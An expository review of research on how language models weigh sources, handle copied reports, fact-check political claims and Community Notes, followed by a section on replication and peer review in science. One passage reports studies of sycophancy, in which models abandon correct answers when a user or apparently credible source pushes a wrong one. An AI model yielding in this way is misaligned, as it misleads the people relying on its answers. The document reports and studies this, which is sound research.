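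A model might show poor source discernment because it misjudges outlets, or because it judges them well but doesn't act on those judgments. To separate these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues used a prompt that asked the model to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 and then update more for more reliable sources. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, so they were only moderately accurate. The size of the update correlated at only 0.089 with the published scores and at 0.46 with the model's own ratings. Both failures therefore contribute to poor discernment. The 0.46 may overstate how much the ratings influenced the updates, because the model was given the figure before it rated the outlet, and an implausible figure could have lowered both the rating and the update.

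Asking models for a rating first raised source discernment. Telling them to treat the task as Bayesian updating also raised it, but they then changed their answers too readily, and truth discernment fell. Models kept more of their correct answers when the prompt made them first decide whether the original answer was right. Step-by-step reasoning improved two of the truth-related measures.

One objection to this design is that a user who reports what an outlet said may be mistaken or lying, so a sensible judge might discount the report whatever the outlet. The researchers therefore repeated the test on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini with two new wordings. In one, they told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the outlet gave this figure. In the other, they presented the figure as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037. With 2,000 trials per condition,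 the test could have missed a slight improvement, but not a large one.

### When the prompt states the track record

To tell real outlets apart, a model has to remember which ones are reliable. Newer models respond much more strongly when the prompt supplies that information. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong option was right. The models switched to the wrong option more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated record of past accuracy rose.

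But models that resist bad suggestions also tend to resist good ones. In a further test, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was harder to mislead largely because it was less likely to change its answer in response to any suggestion, right or wrong. When Shapira and colleagues disabled 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in two small open-weight models, the models also became less responsive to reliable sources.

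Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether a model that can identify the better track record also uses it to choose between claims. In their scenarios, two sources with unequal records contradict each other. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim it would support. They then swapped the records and measured how much the model's choices changed. A model that always sides with the better record scores 100 points, and one that ignores the records scores 0. The researchers also measured how much the choices depended on how independent the evidence was.

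| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of independence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could read the records, but they differed widely in how much the records affected their choices. The scenarios had no correct answer, so a low score is not always a mistake. GPT-6 Sol, for example, may have ignored independence because it decided every case by the records. Still, Qwen3.8-27B made almost no use of either the records or independence. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that older models failed to act on known reliability, and this failure persists in some newer models but not others. Instructions can reduce it. When Zhang and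 colleagues gave two other models an explicit principle for weighing evidence, the effect of the records rose by 39 points in one and 47 in the other.

A track record is also evidence about some subjects and not others. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, told six models about a fictional village where one man had forecast the river level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10 of 20. Each man then endorsed explanations of local events, for example that a summer fever came from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. In five models, an endorsement from the better forecaster rather than the worse one raised belief in the natural explanations by 18 to 30 points out of 100, but in the spiritual ones by less than 6. In the sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, the track record had little effect beyond river forecasts.

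Spiritual explanations started near zero, which left little room for differences. Guan therefore also asked the models to answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist. The gap between natural and spiritual claims remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B. Restricting the record in this way is reasonable, since skill at forecasting rivers is weak evidence of knowledge about spirits.

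The models' judgements in Guan's other tests are harder to justify. People in 24 countries had rated obscure New Age statements as more credible when they came from a scientist (4.34 on a seven-point scale) than from a spiritual leader (3.69). The models mostly favoured the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements in physics vocabulary, most switched to the scientist, although the new versions were just as meaningless. Their judgements seem to have depended on whether the speaker suited the wording, which is no evidence that a statement is true. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so other wordings might give different results.

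### Kinds of source and the effect of repetition

A model can recognise a source's type even if it has never encountered that source. To see which types models favour, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts for *Whose Facts Win?*. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or other subject, and asked 13 open-weight models which version was right. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added the sources' names, and showed every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the table that came first.

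The models largely agreed on a ranking, with government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to both individuals and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which fits the popularity effect in real outlets. Their stated preferences did not always match their choices. When the researchers asked a model directly which source was more credible, its answer contradicted the preference shown by its choices in 38 of 195 comparisons.

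No ranking of this kind is right for every claim. Schuster and colleagues point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible about their own circumstances than the official account. A preference for government agencies is at least a defensible starting point, but mere repetition could overturn it. The researchers set one agency's table against social media in three ways:

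| How the social media version appeared | Average shift caused (percentage points) | Version the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table naming both accounts | 6.2 | Government |
| Two identical tables from one account | 30.0 | Social media |

The models responded strongly to seeing one account's table twice and only weakly to a second account. This is nearly the opposite of Goldman's standard, under which two accounts may have separate knowledge and deserve some extra weight, but a table from one account deserves no more weight for being repeated.

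An instruction to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then tried further training on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. They kept a frozen copy of the original as a teacher and trained a second copy to minimise

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

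Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student for answering differently when one of the tables appears twice.

This training, together with a prompt to consider the sources, reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% in conflicts between a government agency and an unattributed table, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the agency. The training examples contained only newspapers and individuals, so the effect carried over to new types of source. But the experiment tested only one small model, and the repeated tables were identical, so a simple program could have removed the duplicates. The training also taught the student model only to disregard repeats, with no examples in which agreement between different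 sources should count.

### Copies that look like confirmation

Repetition in the news is harder to spot. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the copies were news agency stories, syndicated pieces or articles shared between papers with the same owner. The researchers then gave four models false claims about invented people, each supported by one or more news reports, and counted how often each model accepted the claim.

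| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Since the people didn't exist, the models had only the reports to go on, and they accepted true claims about them at nearly the same rates. The error of interest is therefore believing a claim more because other outlets have copied it, as Llama and phi4 did, rather than believing a single report. Much of the effect came from the variety of outlet names. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

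The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was too small to be statistically significant, but the model accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. It was also the only model to follow the note about a shared source consistently, but it overcorrected. A story that three outlets reprint provides as much evidence as one report, and the model had accepted 64% of claims backed by one report. With the note, it accepted none and called 90% false.

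Removing copied reports before the model reads them avoids relying on its judgement. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The model then accepted 9% of copied lies, down from at least 57%, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. However, text-matching software missed every copy that a language model had reworded. A second detector, which checks whether a report names anyone or anything new, caught most of those copies but only 17% of the reports that journalists had derived from a shared source.

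Many reports are only partly independent of one another. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built artificial cases in which the right weight is known exactly. Two sources each issue three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. They varied the correlation between errors in reports from the same source and told the models all the relevant figures. If the errors are unrelated, three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports. At a correlation of 0.3 they are worth 1.7 independent reports, at 0.6 they are worth 1.3, and at 1 only one.

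A common remedy for double counting is to tell a model to count each source once. When errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this rule in all 744 cases, and their answers became less accurate. The mean squared distance between their stated probabilities and the exact ones rose by 0.044. That is almost exactly the error the rule itself introduces, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 cases and improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when errors were unrelated and more accurate when the reports were pure copies.

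The strongest models can combine independent reports correctly when the prompt specifies how the reports are related. Search results seldom include this information, so a model has to infer it from whatever the pages contain about their origins. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a message's claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing verifies that origin. The same study found that models adopt a source's errors more often when those errors match wrong answers the models already found plausible.

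## Checking public claims as true or false

Mike Pence, a former US vice president, once argued that American abortion law "today" was closer to the law in China and North Korea than to the law in Western Europe. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rated this Mostly False. Anyone who checks such a claim must work out what it says, find evidence, weigh the evidence and choose a label. Millions of people now ask language models to do all of this, and the models can make mistakes at every step.

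### Working out what the claim says

Pence could have meant how late in pregnancy the law allows an abortion, or he could have meant everything that affects access, including exceptions, costs and waiting periods. The result of the comparison may depend on which he meant. It also depends on the date, because the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of PolitiFact claims with the speaker's name but no date, so a model would have had to guess which law "today" referred to.

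Some claims are about what a person said or believes, and they can be true even if the statement or belief is false. For example, PolitiFact checked whether a video showed Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic". Models have trouble with this distinction when the belief is the user's. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* describes a study from November 2025 in which James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. In some of the tasks, a user stated a belief, and the correct response was to confirm that the user held it, even if it was false.

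Models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. They tended to correct the user instead. When the belief belonged to someone else ("Mary believes that..."), the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%. The newer models were about 91% accurate when asked whether a statement was true, so ignorance of the facts does not explain the gap. They were judging whether the belief was true when the question was whether the user held it. The same mistake would spoil a fact-check of "most voters think crime is rising", because that claim can be true even if crime is falling.

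### Finding the evidence

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, the newest from March 2025. The main comparison used 6,137 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and 2024. For each claim, a model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels (True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire) or answer that it did not have enough information.

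The researchers scored the answers with macro F1, which starts from two numbers for each label. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that match PolitiFact's verdict. Recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses of the label that the model reproduced. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the six labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A perfect match scores 1, and picking labels at random would score about 0.16 on these claims.

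| Model | Unaided | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |

Without help, GPT-4o chose PolitiFact's label for 27% of the claims. Answering "False" every time would have matched 31%. The unaided models were clearly poor at this six-label test, although its scoring is harsh, since choosing Mostly True for a True claim counts as the same error as choosing Pants on Fire.

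Reasoning at length before answering helped little. Three of the four reasoning models scored an average of 0.06 higher than the non-reasoning models used for comparison, and the fourth, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 0.03 lower. We would expect this if the models mainly lacked facts, since longer reasoning does not supply a voting record or a budget figure.

The benefit of web search depended on the product. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its answers and scored slightly lower with search than without it. GPT-4o gained 0.50 with search, but 46% of its answers with search linked to the PolitiFact article the label came from, so it had probably often found the verdict along with the evidence.

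### When the evidence includes the verdict

The largest gains came from a database that DeVerna and colleagues built. They had GPT-3.5 summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles, then gave the models the three, six or nine summaries most similar to each claim. Macro F1 rose by 233% on average.

Percentages exaggerate the gains of models that started near zero. Llama 3.2 11B improved by as much as 351% but reached only 0.66, while the search version of GPT-4o improved by 21% and reached 0.92, the best score in the study. Most models still gained a very large number of points, so the content of the summaries matters more than this exaggeration.

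Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of claims, the six summaries a model received included the one for the matching article. A model could therefore do very well by finding the right summary and copying its label. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are held back by a lack of access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. Their results support the claim about access much better than the claim about reasoning, because the models had little reasoning left to do.

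The rise shows that a model can match a claim to an existing fact-check and report the result. That is useful, since politicians and viral posts often repeat claims that somebody has already checked. To find out whether models can weigh political evidence, researchers would have to remove the verdicts, and probably the articles' conclusions, from the summaries. Even then, PolitiFact's journalists would have chosen the evidence. Their labels are also the ground truth, so a model that copied their mistakes would be scored as correct.

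A new claim has no existing fact-check for a model to copy. Most of the claims in the study were old, and DeVerna and colleagues warn that models may do worse on breaking news.

### Weighing the evidence and choosing a label

Models sometimes misreport a document they have been given. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported claims when summarising a text. As of 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did so in 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did so in 5.6%, so newer models are not reliably better at this. An unsupported detail need not change the verdict of a fact-check, but verdicts often depend on such details.

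Irrelevant facts about the speaker could also affect a judgement. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) showed seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same claims from posters who differed only in their jobs, such as line cook and accountant. None of the models judged claims from lower-status posters less credible. All seven judged claims less credible when the poster had two earlier posts rated false, which is reasonable if the adjustment is not too large. Six of the models rated how likely a claim was to be false out of 100, and these ratings rose by 1.3 to 7.0 points.

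Choosing the right label can also be difficult for reasons that have little to do with truth. DeVerna and colleagues gave the models definitions in which False and Pants on Fire both mean that a statement is inaccurate, and Pants on Fire adds that it is ridiculous. With both search and summaries, GPT-4o found 98% of the False claims but only 64% of the Pants on Fire ones, and it seems to have labelled most of the rest False. That mistake would not mislead a reader about whether to believe the claim.

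The models were also poor at identifying missing evidence. In the few cases where the database did not return the matching summary, they often gave a label anyway. When they answered "not enough information", the database had often returned the matching summary.

### Why a "false" verdict is usually right

Fact-checkers mostly write about claims they suspect are wrong. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined about 116,000 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations and found that only 8% were "true". Test sets built from fact-checkers' verdicts have the same imbalance, so they overstate the accuracy of any model that tends to answer "false".

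GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, leans toward calling claims false. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), it correctly identified 90.8% of the 1,958 claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, but only 65.7% of the 201 rated true or mostly true. Because most of these claims were false, 96% of the model's "false" verdicts were right. If half the claims had been true and the model had identified each kind at the same rates, only 73% would have been right.

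The smaller GPT-5.4 mini rated how misleading each claim was, giving true claims an average of 0.73 and false ones 0.91. The researchers had to set the threshold at 0.86 to separate them. The model could tell the two groups apart to some extent, but its scores were so poorly calibrated that anyone who took them at face value would have thought nearly every claim misleading.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true claims a model judges correctly and the share of false claims it judges correctly. A model therefore gains no advantage by favouring the more common answer, and flipping a coin would score about 0.5. GPT-5.4 scores 0.78, so it would misjudge about 22% of claims in a set with equal numbers of true and false ones.

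In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) looked beyond American politics. They took 5,000 claims in 47 languages from 174 fact-checking organisations, keeping only those with a clear true or false rating, and raised the share of true claims to about 41%. They tested nine older models, from the small Llama-2 7B to GPT-4o and o1-preview. Most prompts resembled what a member of the public might type, such as "Is this true?", in the language of the claim.

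The researchers recorded how often a model gave a definite verdict (its certainty rate) and how often those verdicts were right (its selective accuracy). Llama-2 7B gave a verdict on up to 88% of claims and was right about 60% of the time. GPT-4o was right up to 89% of the time but gave a verdict on fewer than 40% of claims. At those rates, out of 100 claims, Llama-2 7B would get about 35 wrong, while GPT-4o would get about four wrong and leave more than 60 unanswered.

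Qazi and colleagues compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overrate themselves. The comparison is loose because they counted an answer as uncertain if it contained a word such as "probably", so the certainty rate measures how bluntly a model answers, not what probability it assigns. The result is still a practical concern because fact-checkers with little money are the most likely to use small models. The models also performed worse in languages other than English and on claims from the Global South, where many of those fact-checkers work.

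### Grok and Perplexity on X

Users of the social network X can tag an AI bot under a post and ask whether the post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1.67 million such requests in English, made between February and September 2025 to Grok, X's built-in assistant, and to a bot from Perplexity. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

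Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both bots rated. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false, so at least one was wrong. Human fact-checkers also rated 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with a human 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

The human figure may look like the highest score a bot could get, but it is not. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that two checkers are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

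0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A judge who was always right would agree with each checker 80% of the time, which is more often than the checkers agree with each other. The bots agreed with the checkers less often than the checkers agreed with each other, which therefore suggests that the bots judged less accurately. The bots may also have drawn the lines between ratings in different places, which is a common reason checkers disagree with each other. For example, a post can contain a correct figure and a misleading conclusion, and two careful people may disagree about whether to call it false.

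The gap between bots and humans is less certain than it looks from those numbers. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through its API, the channel for software developers, agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. How a company sets up a model for the public can evidently make its verdicts worse. Wack and Warren also cite a revised version of the study from September 2026, with 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%), though neither rate was high.

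Errors by these bots matter because people believe the bots. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading a bot's fact-check changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When participants knew the verdict came from Grok, their reactions differed by party.

Wack and Warren studied a later sample, from January and February 2026, in which Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4% of them true. That share is far above the 8% in professional fact-checks, so a bot that leaned towards "false" would mislead many of the people who ask. The 51.4% is based on Grok's own verdicts. When the researchers had Perplexity's search model check a sample, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, but two models can make the same mistake.

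Grok also gives readers little help in verifying its verdicts. Fewer than a third of its answers (30.4%) identified a specific source, by name or by link. Another 59.8% mentioned only unspecified reports or searches, and the remainder contained no evidence at all.

### Claims that nobody has checked yet

In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began putting questions to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) shortly before publishing its fact-checks, and again afterwards. The earlier questions were meant to test the models before they could draw on Full Fact's own articles. The charity found 39 major errors in five months.

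Most of the mistakes involved pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake photograph of a broken aeroplane window as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and labelled genuine footage of a market fire as AI-generated. Grok and ChatGPT misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as being from Tel Aviv.

Some answers improved after Full Fact published its articles, but other errors remained. All the models that had been wrong about the aeroplane window now gave the correct answer, and several corrections elsewhere cited Full Fact. Grok withdrew an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

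Full Fact lists the errors but not how many questions it asked, so its log cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its consumer website debunked the same claims. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images. A model that cannot open the link can only guess what the image shows, so it should say that it cannot see the image.

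Consumer chatbots with web access did better in a test from July 2026. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to write 30 questions about 15 recent falsehoods from Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Half the questions assumed the falsehood was true. For example, one asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did.

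NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it began by rejecting the falsehood, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly, and the test could not detect excessive suspicion. NewsGuard had also written a fact-check of every story, so some of the answers may have been available online. Claude's answers linked to state-aligned sites more often when it failed than when it succeeded, which suggests that poor sources were part of the problem.

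### Notes that both sides find helpful

X also has a slower way of checking posts. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes about posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X publishes a note beneath the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have been writing notes too, which humans rate in the same way.

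The scoring method estimates a position for each rater from past ratings, and these positions largely follow political lines, with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right. It then fits an equation to the ratings:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). Suppose the average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and each rater's political position is either −1 (left) or +1 (right). If raters on the left give a note 1 and raters on the right give it 0, the equation fits with a slant of −0.5 and a helpfulness of 0. If both sides give it 1, the slant is 0 and the helpfulness is 0.5. Only helpfulness counts towards publication, so support from one side is not enough.

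Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X, then wrote a note if it judged there was enough evidence for one. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

Raters preferred the AI notes. Among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, after adjusting for differences between individual notes and raters. Among right-leaning raters, the advantage was only about 0.01. The AI notes did best on health and conspiracy theories, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, the kind of material that caused many of the errors in Full Fact's log.

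Yet X published 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this gap to timing. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so most of the human notes came first and collected more ratings. The scoring method pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), and the publication rates no longer differed significantly.

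These scores measure people's opinions of a note and don't compare it with the facts. If left and right share a misconception, a note that repeats it can win support from both, and an accurate note that embarrasses one side may never appear. Raters praised the AI notes for neutral language and better sources, which make an accurate note more useful but can also make a wrong one more persuasive. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) warns that the volunteers can favour popularity over truth, and that their notes often lag behind expert fact-checks. Agreement between opponents is still some evidence that a note is accurate, because it rules out the simplest kind of partisan error.

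Across the whole platform, AI notes are more likely to be published than human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 AI notes between September 2025 and March 2026, of which X published 18.0%, compared with 8.9% of human notes. This comparison slightly understates the human rate, because about 18% of human notes defended a post as not misleading, and Wack and Warren found that X's rules never allow such notes to appear. Leaving them out raises the human rate to about 11%. The AI and human writers also chose different posts, a problem that Li and Bakker's design avoids.

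On 5 May 2026, AI programs wrote 59% of the notes rated helpful, according to *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports that a small group of hobbyists and researchers runs these programs, and that their set-up determines which topics and languages receive notes. The programs often cite Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact, so much of what they add to a post repeats the work of human reporters and fact-checkers. They can submit a note only if it calls the post misleading, so a reader who doubts an accurate post will never see a Community Note confirming it, though they can get an answer from Grok in about a minute.

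## How science tests its own findings

Fact-checkers and Community Notes writers often rely on published research, especially for claims about health. That research can be wrong because of fraud, but honest researchers who use statistics correctly also publish false findings. Scientists have several ways of catching these errors.

### How honest research produces false findings

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of which are true. Their studies have 50% power, meaning a study of a true hypothesis has a 50% chance of producing a statistically significant result. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, 5% of the studies of false hypotheses also produce one.

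| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| False hypotheses | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Only 50 of the 95 positive results are right, or about 53%. If b is the share of hypotheses that are true, the general rule is

share of positive results that are true = (power × b) / (power × b + threshold × (1 − b))

If half of the hypotheses were true, the share of positive results that are true would rise to 91%. If the proportion of true hypotheses stayed at 10% and power fell to 20%, only 31% of positive results would be true. A researcher who tries several reasonable analyses and reports whichever one is significant also lowers the share, because false hypotheses then get more than one chance to pass. If 15% of false hypotheses passed instead of 5%, only 27% of positive results would be true.

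Journals prefer positive results, so many of the other 905 tests never appear in print. Publishing them would not change the 53%, but readers could see how often a particular claim had failed. If 20 teams independently test the same false hypothesis, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets a significant result, and readers may see only that result. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that 89.6% of some 3,000 results in a sample of 200 papers were significant. At 50% power, we would expect no more than 50% of results to be significant, even if every hypothesis were true.

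Selecting for significant results also exaggerates the effects that are real. At 50% power, a true effect sits on the significance threshold, so a study detects it only when chance pushes the estimate upwards. The estimates that cross the threshold are on average 41% too large. Vu and Faridani think low power matters more for replication than selective publication does. They prove that if journals select only on the p-value, selection changes how many findings with a given p-value get published, but not how likely each one is to replicate.

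### Peer review

Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference normally asks a few researchers in the field to review it. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much the decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which made different decisions on about a quarter of them. In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

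The committees agreed on most papers largely because both rejected most of them. If each accepted 23 papers out of 100 and they disagreed on 23, then each accepted 11 or 12 that the other rejected, so a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted list. Committees that chose at random would have disagreed on about 35 papers. Cortes and Lawrence later found that reviewers' scores did not predict how often accepted papers were cited, although they had some predictive value for rejected ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

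Agreement between reviewers does not make them accurate, and some disagreement is reasonable because they also judge novelty and importance. More fundamentally, reviewers mostly just read the paper. They seldom rerun the analysis and almost never repeat the study, so peer review is the scientific check most like asking a language model to assess a paper.

### Running the same analysis again

A much larger project, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), has tested papers that had already passed peer review. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began funding it in 2019. Adam Russell, who had the idea, wanted a kind of credit score for science, according to The New York Times (2026). The programme's 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018, and tested some of these claims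 in three ways. They published the main results in April 2026.

Reproduction is the least demanding test, in which an analyst runs the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gives the reported result. It can fail because of a coding mistake, a copying error or poor record keeping. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and found them available for only 24%. The team rebuilt some of the missing datasets from their original sources and assessed 143 papers. It reproduced 54% of them precisely and 74% at least approximately.

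"Approximately" means that effects came within 15% of the reported values and p-values within 0.05. A result could therefore still count if its p-value changed from 0.04 to 0.07, which is no longer significant.

Many of the failures may reflect missing information more than wrong results. Analysts precisely reproduced 77% of papers whose authors had shared both data and code, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). They reproduced only 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census. A rebuilt dataset can differ from the original because the paper omitted a small step in preparing it. Miske and colleagues also counted a paper as a failure if the files its authors had supplied were unusable.

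A successful reproduction shows that a paper reports its analysis correctly, but it can't reveal a flaw in the study itself. For example, rerunning the original power-posing analysis would not have shown that winning a bet might have raised participants' testosterone.

### Trying other reasonable analyses

Competent analysts given the same data and question can make different choices, such as which participants to leave out or which other variables to adjust for. A robustness test measures how much those choices change the result. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and several hundred co-authors (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave it, with the original data, to at least five analysts. Each analyst independently chose a method and reported one main result.

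Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The analysts agreed less about the size of effects. Only 34% of their estimates fell within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and 57% fell within 0.20. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original papers.

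For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst supported the original conclusion. If each reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree for only about 22% of claims. Disagreement was therefore concentrated in some claims, so a judge could in principle learn to recognise the robust ones. Study design is one clue. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. Sample size and the analysts' own ratings of their expertise made no visible difference.

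These figures may make the literature look more reliable than it is. Aczel and colleagues excluded studies whose original results they could not reproduce. The analysts had also seen the published papers, which may have drawn them towards the original method. On the other hand, some analysts may have wanted to find something new.

### Repeating the study on new data

Of the three tests, only replication brings in new evidence. Tyner and colleagues attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, either by rerunning the study or by finding existing data that the original researchers had not used. They asked those researchers for their materials, sent each plan to independent reviewers and registered it publicly before starting.

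By the most common standard, a significant result in the original direction, 49% of the papers replicated, as did 55% of the individual claims. The replication found no significant effect in 40% of papers and a significant effect that did not match the original pattern in 10%. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so the typical share fell from about 6% to 1%.

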